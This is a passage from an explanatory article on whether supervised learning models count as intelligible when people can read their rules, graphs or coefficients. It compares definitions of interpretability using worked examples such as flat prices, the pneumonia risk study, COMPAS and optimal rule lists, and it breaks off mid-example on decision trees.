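# Whether a supervised learning model is intelligible when people can read its rules, graphs or coefficients

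## The proposed definition and the models it covers

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning that works from examples with known answers. To predict the prices of flats, for example, an analyst collects records of flats that have sold, each with its floor area, distance from the city centre and sale price. An algorithm fits a function to these records, and the function then estimates the price of a flat that is still on the market. Floor area and distance are the features, or input variables; the price is the target; the fitted function is the model. The training data are usually written as N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ holds the features of flat i and yᵢ is its price. Fitting means searching for a function F that keeps the average error between F(x) and y small. Hospitals estimate a patient's risk of death from age, heart rate and blood tests in the same way.

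Some fitted functions are short enough to write on an index card, and researchers commonly call these models intelligible or interpretable. Writers often use the two words interchangeably, as Vaughan and Wallach observe in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, and they have not agreed on what either one means. Other fitted functions combine thousands or millions of numbers, and people call them black boxes. That term has two senses. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) applies it to models whose mechanisms are too complex for people to understand directly, while Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, apply it to proprietary language models that their users cannot look inside.

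### One task in four forms

Suppose the target is a flat's price in thousands of euros. The numbers that follow are purely illustrative. A rule list for the task could have three lines:

1. If the floor area is at least 80 m², predict 400.
2. Otherwise, if the centre is at most 3 km away, predict 300.
3. Otherwise, predict 200.

The first rule that matches gives the prediction, so the order of the rules matters. A flat of 60 m² that lies 2 km from the centre fails rule 1 and meets rule 2, so its predicted price is 300. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) distinguishes such lists from decision sets, in which each rule gives its prediction independently of the others.

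A decision tree asks questions in sequence, and each answer determines the next question:

- Is the floor area at least 80 m²?
  - Yes. Is the centre at most 3 km away? If yes, predict 480; if no, predict 350.
  - No. Is the centre at most 3 km away? If yes, predict 300; if no, predict 200.

A path is one route from the tree's top question to a prediction, and the tree again predicts 300 for the 60 m² flat. Writing one rule for each path turns a tree into rules, but *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) notes that rules cannot always be turned into a tree.

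A linear model multiplies each feature by a number, its coefficient, and adds the results:

price = 50 + 4 × area − 10 × distance

For the same flat, this gives 50 + 240 − 20 = 270. The coefficient 4 means that every extra square metre adds 4,000 euros to the prediction, whatever the flat's size or location in the city.

An additive model relaxes that last condition. It replaces each coefficient with a curve, so that price = 250 + f₁(area) + f₂(distance), and a reader gets two graphs instead of two numbers. The left half of this table gives points on the curve for area, the right half points on the curve for distance:

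| Floor area (m²) | f₁ | Distance (km) | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −90 | 0 | +60 |
| 60 | 0 | 2 | +30 |
| 90 | +70 | 5 | −10 |
| 120 | +100 | 10 | −20 |

The prediction for the 60 m² flat is now 250 + 0 + 30 = 280. The first curve rises steeply and then flattens, while the second falls near the centre and levels off further out. If both curves were straight lines, this would be the linear model again. When the target is an event such as death, the sum is the logarithm of the odds, and a fixed formula converts it to a probability.

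The tree is the only model in which a central address is worth more to a large flat (130) than to a small one (100). This is an interaction, meaning that the joint effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects. The linear formula and the pair of curves cannot represent an interaction unless the analyst adds a term for the two features together, which a reader can inspect as a heat map.

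### The definition and its two halves

Models in these forms are the natural candidates for the following definition:

> A supervised model is intelligible if and only if people can understand the rules, graphs or coefficients in which it is written.

"If and only if" combines two claims, and a counterexample to one does not refute the other. The first is that readable form is sufficient, so a model is intelligible once people can understand its rules, graphs or coefficients. The second is that readable form is necessary, so a model that people cannot read in this way is unintelligible, whatever else they know about it.

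"Understand" must be defined before anyone can test whether people understand a model. If it means grasping everything that follows from the rules, the definition is nearly circular, because it then calls a model intelligible when people understand it. The definition is more informative if "understand" means only that a person can follow the model symbol by symbol and knows, for instance, which rule applies or what a coefficient multiplies.

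The strict form of the definition makes a common assumption more precise. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim complain in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) that interpretability "is often equated with the presence of logical or structured models" and so goes unexamined. People usually defend the assumption by saying that these forms resemble human thought. For example, *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) pairs coefficients with attribution and rules with deduction. It is also convenient to judge a model by its structure. When Billa, Orlandi and colleagues compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), they used structural measures such as tree size as stand-ins for interpretability, because many aspects of it depend on subjective human judgement.

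Readable rules may not be enough to make even a very short model intelligible. If a weighted mixture of twelve building measurements replaces "floor area" in the rule list, the list still has three lines, but a buyer can no longer tell what the threshold means. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) concludes more generally that structure alone does not guarantee interpretability, so it also calls for understandable variables.

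Readable rules, graphs or coefficients may not be necessary for intelligibility, because some methods that researchers list as interpretable lack them. Billa and colleagues, for example, include k-nearest neighbours. To price a flat, this method finds, say, the five most similar flats in the records and averages their prices. It has no fitted rules, graphs or coefficients, yet the procedure is familiar to anyone who has used an estate agent. Bibal and Frénay (2016), in *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning*, suggest that a very simple support vector machine, a type of classifier usually counted as a black box, may be more interpretable than a very complex decision tree. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, offer a formal criterion that a large regression can fail and a neural network with few connections can pass, which would count against readable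 form as both a sufficient and a necessary condition. A defender could add sets of similar examples and small networks to the list of readable forms, but the definition would then cover whatever people turn out to understand instead of naming particular forms.

Post-hoc explanations pose a different problem for the necessity claim. These are accounts of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. One such method, LIME, fits a small linear model to a black box's behaviour around a single case. People can read the linear model's coefficients, but the black box remains unintelligible under the definition. This strictness is reasonable because, as Vaughan and Wallach point out, such explanations may not reflect how the original model behaves. A rule list avoids this problem because the text a person reads is the model itself.

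### Where the idea came from

Statisticians were fitting linear models long before anyone spoke of machine learning. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) trace the practice to Gauss and Legendre at the start of the nineteenth century. They describe the approach as restricting a model's form in advance. Statisticians introduced additive models in the 1980s.

Researchers who built rule-learning programs had a more explicit commitment. In 1983 Ryszard Michalski held that the descriptions these programs generate should resemble the way people represent knowledge. In 1988 Donald Michie sorted learning systems into three grades, restated in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). A weak learner predicts better after seeing data. A strong learner also expresses what it has found in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner communicates it in a way that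 measurably improves people's own performance. The definition above roughly matches Michie's strong grade. His third grade suggests that legible symbols and human understanding already looked like separate achievements. Accuracy was much easier to measure than comprehensibility, though, and Muggleton and colleagues (2018) argue in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* that this is why the field turned to judging models on accuracy alone in the 1990s.

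Much of the present use of the phrase "intelligible models" comes from *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, by Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012). They wanted models in which "users can understand the contribution of individual features", and they argued that additive models offer this with a modest loss of accuracy. In one example, they predicted the strength of concrete from its age and ingredients, using 1,030 samples. Strength rises almost in a straight line with cement, but its relationship to water and age is sharply curved, so the slopes of a linear model would mislead a reader. The typical error was 10.43 for the linear model, 4.89 for their best additive method and 4.98 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The additive model compared less well on a task that involved distinguishing the letters A to M from the rest of the alphabet. It erred on 17%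 of cases and the random forest on 6%, because additive models leave out interactions between features.

Lou and colleagues also graded the forms for intelligibility, giving linear models three plus signs, additive models two and unrestricted models one. They assigned these grades by judgement; their experiments measured prediction error and involved no readers. They accepted that a readable form is not always enough, writing that even linear models "lose intelligibility when there are hundreds of terms". Molnar and colleagues concede the same about deep decision trees.

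### What people want it for

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s hospital project that *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts. The aim was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best, scoring 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. But a rule learner trained for the same task produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to send asthmatics home would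 have put them in danger.

The team could have corrected the asthma pattern in the neural network, but they rejected the network because they could not see what other such patterns it contained. They chose logistic regression, where they could find the asthma coefficient and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with some pairwise terms to data from the project. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the graphs showed two more suspicious patterns, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk.

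Besides checking a model for errors, people want to contest its decisions and learn from it. Vaughan and Wallach cite a school evaluation system whose rating of one teacher changed dramatically from one year to the next. It relied only on students' test scores, and administrators who knew that could have trusted it less. American law requires lenders to explain their credit decisions, which is why the industry mostly uses simple models. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, note that scientists use machine learning to gain insight from large datasets, and that the Go program AlphaGo transformed human understanding of the game. AlphaGo is an awkward example for the definition because it runs on neural networks, and players learned from its moves without reading any rules.

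These uses require different information. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, while an engineer looking for a fault needs to see far more of the model. The definition refers to "people" without specifying which people.

### The model and the world

Anyone who read the asthma rule understood that the fitted function lowers the predicted risk when a patient has asthma. But someone who concluded that asthma protects against pneumonia would have been badly wrong. To work out what the rule meant, the researchers needed knowledge of medicine and hospital routine that the rule did not contain.

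The function and the part of the world that the data describe are therefore two separate things to understand. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for the ability to connect that structure with knowledge of the subject. They hold that interpretability without explainability is relatively common. Fürnkranz and colleagues imagine a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which is easy to follow but doesn't fit what people know about weather.

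The distinction between understanding the function and understanding the world is especially important for questions about causes. Molnar and colleagues give the example that wet ground today helps to predict tomorrow's weather, but hosing down the street will not bring rain. Likewise, the coefficient of 4 in the flat formula does not mean that a ten-square-metre extension will add 40,000 euros to a flat's price, because larger flats may also be in newer buildings. Caruana and colleagues warn that intelligible models make causal readings tempting. If an analyst adds or removes a feature and fits the model again, the graphs of the remaining features can change, even though nothing about the disease has changed. The sufficiency claim is far more plausible for the function than for the world, but the doctor and the scientist mostly care about the world.

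A reader may also understand a single prediction without understanding the whole model. Fürnkranz and colleagues observe that a complete rule set describes the model, while the one rule that applies to a case can serve as the explanation for that case. The difference grows with the size of the model. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model, for the risk that a discharged patient returns to hospital within 30 days, and it had more than 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, they showed only the six terms that raised the risk most, and they acknowledged that six terms give an incomplete picture of a patient. For the first patient, whose predicted risk was 93%, the leading terms were counts of hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. A doctor could quickly understand that prediction and still not know what to expect for the second patient, whose risk was just as high but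 whose six leading terms were all drugs, most of them connected with chemotherapy.

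## Competing definitions of an interpretable model

Researchers who call a model interpretable may be judging its type, its size, its value to a particular reader or the cost of computing explanations from it. Four models help to show how far these standards diverge: a linear model with 500 features, the three-question tree from the flat example, a list of 200 rules, and a neural network small enough to print in full:

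h₁ = max(0, area − 5 × distance − 30)
h₂ = max(0, area − 90)
price = 200 + 4 × h₁ − 2 × h₂

A neural network uses its inputs to compute intermediate quantities called hidden units, here h₁ and h₂. Each is a weighted sum that the network replaces with zero if it is negative. For the 60 m² flat 2 km from the centre, h₁ is 20 and h₂ is 0, so the predicted price is 280. This network has nine adjustable numbers, while large commercial ones have billions.

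### Model type

The simplest definition is a list of approved model types. *Genomic prediction of plant traits by popular machine learning methods*, for example, describes linear models, decision trees and rule-based systems as "inherently interpretable". Anyone can apply such a definition without looking at the fitted model, just by checking which method produced it.

Authors differ, however, on which types of model they list as interpretable. The list in *Interpretable machine learning methods for predictions in systems biology from omics data* also includes k-nearest neighbours, Bayesian models and neural networks with a single neuron. A type qualifies if specialists have declared that it often has a property such as sparsity, or if it obviously has one, so inclusion depends partly on reputation. A single neuron adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into an output, just as logistic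 regression does, so it could be called either a neural network or a linear model. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* gives "sparse linear models and shallow decision trees" as its examples, which restricts the models by size as well as type.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, criticise the practice of declaring a class of models interpretable and then searching for the best model within it. They think it relies on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They accept that such judgements are reasonable up to a point. But a list of interpretable classes doesn't show whether all the models in a class are equally interpretable, or whether a model that uses few features is more interpretable than one that compares new cases with a few typical examples.

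### Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divided the idea of a transparent model into three properties:

- **Simulatability.** A person can contemplate the whole model at once. In practice, this means working through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time.
- **Decomposability.** Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. This is close to what Lou and colleagues meant by intelligibility.
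- **Algorithmic transparency.** People understand how the training procedure behaves and can prove, for instance, that it will arrive at a unique solution.

Simulatability can refer to the size of the model or to the work needed for one prediction, and these can differ greatly. A balanced decision tree with 1,023 questions uses only ten of them for each prediction. A person can easily follow one case through it but cannot keep the whole tree in mind.

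Lipton admits that "reasonable" time is subjective, but human cognition is so limited that people's ideas of it can differ by only a few orders of magnitude. Models of any type can grow beyond that range. Lipton therefore holds that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable", and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy rule list.

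Decomposability depends on the features. To match a deep network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily engineered features that mean little to anyone, whereas the network can use raw inputs that people recognise. Even a plain feature can have a misleading weight. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, however, because fitting them gives a unique solution as long as no feature is an exact combination of the others. Deep networks have no comparable guarantee, and neither do human brains, which lack all three properties.

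Lipton gives no rule for combining the three properties into one verdict, and argues that anyone who calls a model interpretable should specify the sense. Even a reader who can simulate a model without error may still miss some of its behaviour. In the small network above, for example, the predicted price of a flat 15 km from the centre falls from 200 to 170 as the floor area rises from 90 to 105 m². Anyone can confirm both figures by hand, but a reader who tries only flats within 12 km of the centre will never see the fall.

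### Understandable to whom

For Doshi-Velez and Kim, a system is interpretable if someone can explain or present it "in understandable terms to a human". Because this makes interpretability a fact about people as well as models, they propose three levels of evaluation:

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing the real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the model's help |
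| Human-grounded | Lay people doing a simplified task | Participants predict the model's output, or work out which change to the input would alter it |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A researcher counts the questions in a tree |

Of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation, the first, which tests explanations with people doing the real task, gives the strongest evidence but takes the most time and money. The last takes much less because it replaces people with a measure such as the number of questions in a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it appropriate mainly when earlier experiments with people have validated the measure. Using the number of questions assumes that shorter trees are easier to understand, which counting cannot confirm. They also expect intelligibility to depend on the reader's expertise and available time. A clinician at a bedside may have seconds to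 understand an explanation, while a scientist studying a dataset may have days.

Their definition is broad enough to include black boxes, such as a neural network with a good enough post-hoc explanation. They write that an evaluation would ideally depend only on the quality of the explanation, whether it is the model itself or a post-hoc account of the model.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Definitions, Methods, and Applications*, tie interpretability even more closely to an audience. They define interpretable machine learning as using models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data, and knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each need a different interpretation of the same genomic model. Murdoch and colleagues also ask for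 predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the world, and descriptive accuracy, which is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. One of their successful cases is a rule list for stroke risk, which other researchers built from the records of 12,586 patients. It has competitive accuracy with only seven if-then statements. An equally short list that predicted strokes badly would be no harder to read, but it would tell doctors little about strokes. Insight has no unit of measurement, so two evaluators could disagree about whether an audience has gained any.

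*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) tries to build the audience into a mathematical definition. It counts a model as interpretable to a user if translating the model's output into the user's terms gives the same result as translating the input into those terms and letting the user reason from there. For example, if a model's predicted price for a flat translates to "expensive", the user should also conclude that the flat is expensive from a description such as "large and central". The two results must match for every possible input. With no limits on the translation, this condition is very weak, and the paper acknowledges that "in principle, any function is interpretable". Checking every input is also impractical, because twenty yes-or-no features already allow more than a million combinations.

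Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, add restrictions for a user with limited time and a fixed vocabulary. The model must use concepts as the user does, its output must depend only on those concepts, and it must combine them in ways the user can handle. They point out that a rule with a thousand conditions can be well defined but still too much for any human to process.

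### Constraints and the case against post-hoc explanation

Another approach builds the user's needs into the model during training. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin describes an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form so that it is either useful to someone" or consistent with what people know about the domain. For example, a property company might require that the predicted price never fall as floor area rises. The small network violates that constraint. Rudin says there can be no all-purpose definition because the right constraints differ between domains.

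Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, express the idea as an optimisation problem:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × Penalty(f), subject to Constraint(f)

The first term is the average error of model f over the n training examples zᵢ. The penalty might be the number of features that f uses, and C determines how much accuracy the analyst will give up to reduce it. The constraint is a condition that f must meet. Many constraints are possible, including the rule about floor area and a requirement that f have a readable form. For tables of meaningful features, Rudin and colleagues usually include sparsity and prefer models whose full calculations people can understand. For images, they recommend specially designed neural networks rather than models restricted to a few pixels.

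The formula gives a way to build models but no test of whether they are interpretable. Rudin and colleagues concede that a solution may still not be interpretable enough to use, and that analysts may have to revise the constraints several times with experts. Taken literally, "useful to someone" also excludes very little.

Rudin's definition belongs to a wider argument that people should stop using black boxes with post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The argument has five parts:

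1. Black boxes are often no more accurate. On data about electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. A model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS.
2. Explanations are unfaithful. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and inferred that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that an approximation can use features that the original does not, because race is correlated with age and criminal history.
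3. Explanations leave out too much. A map of the pixels that an image classifier attends to can look almost the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".
4. Users cannot easily combine a black box's score with other information. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know that.
5. Complicated systems invite mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, most defendants' forms will contain an error.

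The accuracy claim is strongest for tables of meaningful features, and Rudin mostly makes it about such data. Murdoch and colleagues think predictive and descriptive accuracy often conflict on complex data. Lou and colleagues' letter-recognition result supports this view, since their additive model made nearly three times as many errors as a random forest. The fifth point is an objection to long questionnaires, since people would make the same typing errors when entering 130 features into a published linear model.

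The second point is a strong objection to explanations that imitate the whole black box, such as ProPublica's. But an explanation can be partial and still be exactly true. "Your application failed because you have no income, and nothing else on the form could have changed that" may be true of a very complicated model, though such statements are hard to find and prove.

### The cost of computing an explanation

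Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, turned that difficulty into a definition. They compare classes of models by how much computation it takes to answer questions about individual predictions. Suppose a model labels a flat expensive if

5 × central + 3 × renovated + 1 × balcony ≥ 6

where each feature is 1 if the flat has it and 0 if not. A flat with all three scores 9, so the model labels it expensive. One question is how few features would have to change to reverse the label. The answer is one, because without the central location the score drops to 4. Another question asks for the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of features that fixes the label whatever the others are. In symbols, a set S is sufficient for flat x if f(x_S, z) = f(x) for every possible setting z of the features outside S. "Central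 and renovated" is sufficient because it guarantees a score of at least 8, and no single feature is enough. A third question is how many of the possible flats with a central location are expensive. Here it is three out of four.

These answers are easy to find with three features, but the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. Barceló and colleagues worked out which questions remain manageable as models grow. In this table, "fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no method that fast works in all cases, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

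| Question about a prediction | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is its smallest sufficient reason? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| Is a proposed reason sufficient? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| How many completions of a partial description get a "yes"? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

For a linear model, a computer can answer the first three questions, even with 500 features, by sorting the features by how strongly they support the current label and working down from the top. Sorting does not help with exact counting, but a close approximation can be computed quickly. One class of models is strictly more interpretable than another for a given question if the question falls into a strictly easier complexity class for the first class of models. Trees are therefore more interpretable than neural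 networks on all four questions, which agrees with common opinion. Whether trees are more interpretable than linear models depends on the question.

Predictions from rule lists can be harder to explain than the lists' reputation suggests. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, prove that it is computationally hard to find one minimal sufficient reason for a rule list's prediction, meaning a sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped. For a decision tree, this is fast. The difficulty comes from the order of the rules. To find out whether any input reaches the last of 200 rules, a computer must look for one that matches none of the first 199, and in the worst case this is as hard as any problem in the class NP. In their experiments on lists of practical size, however, modern solvers found explanations very efficiently.

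*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that when just two linear models vote in an ensemble, it becomes computationally hard to check a sufficient reason or find the smallest change that alters the prediction. One model can test whether a sum is at least a target and the other whether it is at most the target, so together they test whether the sum equals the target. Finding numbers that add up to an exact target is a classic hard problem. The proof that finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard uses five linear models.

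Small ensembles of trees are much easier. If each of k trees has at most m endpoints, there are at most mᵏ combinations to examine. Three trees with ten endpoints each give up to 1,000 combinations, while a hundred such trees give up to 10¹⁰⁰. When the number of trees is fixed, most of the questions can therefore be answered quickly, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for one tree. Bassan and colleagues advise practitioners to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. This makes sense when a computer has to generate explanations, but a person reading the trees would probably want shallow ones.

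Additive models show the same gap between what is hard for a computer and what is hard for a reader. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found that when features are continuous, the smallest sufficient reason is fast to compute if the curves are splines, which are smooth chains of simple polynomials, but hard to compute if neural networks or large sets of trees generate the curves. Yet the graphs could look nearly identical, and a person would have no reason to find one harder to read than the other.

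Barceló and colleagues describe the worst case in a whole class of models, so their results provide little information about one particular small network. Their ranking also depends on which questions people choose to ask, and they do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability.

### Structure alone

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, writing about physics, describe interpretability as "entirely data and domain-knowledge agnostic", meaning that it doesn't depend on the subject matter or on what the audience knows. It concerns the form of a function and how easily someone can compute or approximate it, which they compare to the length of the shortest description of the model. Newton's law of gravity, for example, is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its measured value or equals 1. They treat whether the constant makes sense to a physicist as a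 separate question of explainability.

Gambhir and colleagues rank formulas with few parameters as the most interpretable, followed by simple machine learning such as ensembles of decision trees, then deep networks, and finally proprietary models. They call this ranking subjective, because the designer or user decides what they can interpret. As the position of proprietary models shows, the ranking depends on access, released code and documentation as well as form. A company could therefore make a model less interpretable by withdrawing its formula from the public, even though the function would stay the same.

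### Six verdicts on four models

The next table applies the six definitions to the four models from the start of this section. It assumes that all features have plain meanings and that, for the questions about computation, each model gives a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a flat is worth more than 300,000 euros.

| Definition | 500-feature linear model | Three-question tree | 200-rule list | Nine-number neural network |
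|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model type | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lipton's properties | Decomposable, with transparent training, but not simulatable | Simulatable and decomposable | Each rule is clear, but the whole list is not simulatable | Simulatable, but the hidden units have no obvious meaning |
| Audience | Plausible for a statistician, doubtful for a buyer | Plausible for almost anyone | Plausible for someone disputing one early rule, doubtful for an auditor | Plausible for an engineer, doubtful for a buyer |
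| Constraint | Additive, but not sparse | Yes, if it suits the task | Logical form, but not sparse | No, because a larger flat can get a lower price |
| Cost of explanation | Fast, except for exact counting | Trivial at this size | Hard in the worst case, often fast in practice | Trivial at this size, though hard for networks in general |
| Structure | Simple form, long description | Yes | Simple form, long description | Short description, though networks usually rank low |

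Only the tree does well under every definition, largely because it is so small. The definitions differ most on the linear model. Nobody can keep 500 weights in mind, but a computer can quickly find the smallest set of features that determines a given prediction. The model may therefore suit someone who wants the reason for one decision, even if it overwhelms an auditor. Under the first two definitions, the network's results are the reverse of the linear model's. It fails by type, but a patient reader can calculate any of its predictions by hand.

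Defining intelligibility by rules, graphs or coefficients gives the same result here as judging by model type, at least if "understand" means following the model symbol by symbol. The linear model counts as intelligible because each of its 500 multiplications is easy to follow, and the list of 200 rules also counts. The network doesn't count because it isn't written in one of those forms, although its three lines are easier to follow than either of the other models.

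The definitions also differ in whether feature names matter. If someone relabels the linear model's inputs x₁ to x₅₀₀ and keeps no record of what they stood for, the model's type, its structure and the amount of computation needed to produce explanations stay the same. But the model is no longer decomposable, and a buyer who learns that x₁₇ and x₂₀₄ determined the price has a sufficient reason that is correct but useless to them.

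## Rule lists and decision trees

People who call rule lists and decision trees intelligible usually argue that the rule or path behind a prediction is also the reason for it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, write that rule lists are interpretable "because the rules provide a reason for each prediction". Their main example predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend within two years:

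1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

An algorithm called CORELS found this three-rule model, which Rudin, who co-wrote the paper, contrasts with COMPAS. Most older programs for learning lists and trees, such as CART and C4.5, are greedy, meaning that they pick the rule or question that looks best at each step and never reconsider it, so nobody knows whether a better model exists. CORELS starts with a set of candidate conditions and searches for the list with the lowest training error plus a penalty for length. It builds lists from the top down and calculates the best score that any completion of an unfinished list could achieve. If a complete list it has already found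 scores better, it discards the unfinished list and all its extensions. Once no unfinished lists are left, the best complete list is provably optimal. On most of the datasets that Angelino and colleagues tried, CORELS found the optimal list within seconds and took about ten minutes to prove it optimal.

The proof covers only the score on the training data. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models are not causal and that nobody should use them to make policy.

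### What "otherwise" hides

A rule in a list applies only if all the earlier ones fail. If p₁, p₂, … are the printed conditions, the full condition of rule k is

not p₁ and not p₂ and … and not pₖ₋₁ and pₖ

For rule 3 of the CORELS list, this means more than three prior offences and not being a man aged 18 to 20. (The failure of rule 2 adds nothing, because nobody has both "two or three" and "more than three" prior offences.) The last line has no printed condition at all, but its full condition is the longest:

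not (male and aged 18–20) and not (aged 21–23 with 2–3 priors) and not (more than 3 priors)

For adults, this works out as three groups:

- women aged 18 to 20 with at most three prior offences
- people aged 21 to 23 with at most one
- people aged 24 or over with at most three

Nothing in the list is secret, but a reader has to do some logic to find these groups.

The list predicts no for a 22-year-old woman with one prior offence. Her age and record are enough to determine this, because no rule matches a 22-year-old of either sex with one prior offence. Her sex and record are also enough, because no rule matches a woman of any age with one prior offence. There are therefore two different reasons for the prediction, and the printed line gives neither.

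The hidden conditions do no harm to the "yes" predictions in this list. Rules 1 to 3 all predict yes, so anyone with more than three prior offences gets a yes, whether or not an earlier rule matches first. The order matters much more when the predictions alternate. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives a list over six yes-or-no features that begins as follows:

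1. If x₁ and x₃, predict 1.
2. Otherwise, if x₂, x₄ and x₆, predict 0.
3. Otherwise, if x₃ but not x₁, predict 1.
4. Otherwise, if x₄ and x₆, predict 0.

Suppose a case has x₂, x₄ and x₆ but none of the other features. Rule 2 is the first to match, so the prediction is 0. These three features don't guarantee a 0, although a reader would naturally give them as the reason. A case that also had x₁ and x₃ would match rule 1 and get a 1. If the absence of x₃ is added to the reason, x₂ stops mattering, because a case without x₂ would drop to rule 4 and still get a 0. One correct reason is therefore "x₄ and x₆ but not x₃", which differs from rule 2 by leaving out x₂ and adding the absence of x₃.

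Angelino and colleagues mention falling rule lists, in which the rules are ordered by decreasing predicted risk. A reader who reaches rule 5 therefore knows at least that the case has a lower predicted risk than cases that matched rules 1 to 4.

### Rules without an order

Decision sets avoid hidden conditions because each rule applies independently of the others. The disadvantage is that two rules can match the same case and give different predictions. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, call this negative overlap. Two rules from their toy example show how easily it happens:

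- If salary is above 0 and size is 140, predict 1.
- If size is above 120 and weight is below 85, predict 0.

A case with a salary, a size of 140 and a weight of 80 matches both rules. The software then needs a way to break the tie, and a reader who has found one matching rule still doesn't know the prediction.

Siala and colleagues measured how often this happens in models from standard software. They analysed 127 rule sets from Orange, a data-mining toolkit, and 180 from Boomer, a library for learning rules, leaving out the few that took more than an hour to check. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, an average of about 50% overlapped in the Orange sets and 99% in the Boomer sets. Siala and colleagues expected extensive overlap in the Boomer sets because Boomer uses boosting, a technique that gains accuracy by combining many overlapping rules. A single Boomer rule is therefore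 only one contribution to a prediction, even though it reads like a complete statement.

### Paths and sufficient reasons

Decision trees have neither of these problems. Every case follows exactly one path, so paths cannot conflict, and each path includes all the conditions that led to the prediction. Any other case that meets those conditions will get the same prediction. Paths are also usually much shorter than the full list of features. The path therefore seems a natural explanation of the prediction. The statistician Leo Breiman, who helped develop CART, wrote, "On interpretability, trees rate an A+."

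A path in a decision tree always contains a sufficient reason, meaning a set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. The path may also include values that aren't needed to fix the prediction. A sufficient reason is minimal if no value can be dropped from it. A case can have several minimal reasons of different lengths, so a minimal reason is not necessarily the smallest.

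Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, show the difference with a tree for the function "x₁ or x₂", which equals 1 if at least one of the two features is 1:

- Is x₁ = 1?
  - Yes. Predict 1.
  - No. Is x₂ = 1? If yes, predict 1; if no, predict 0.

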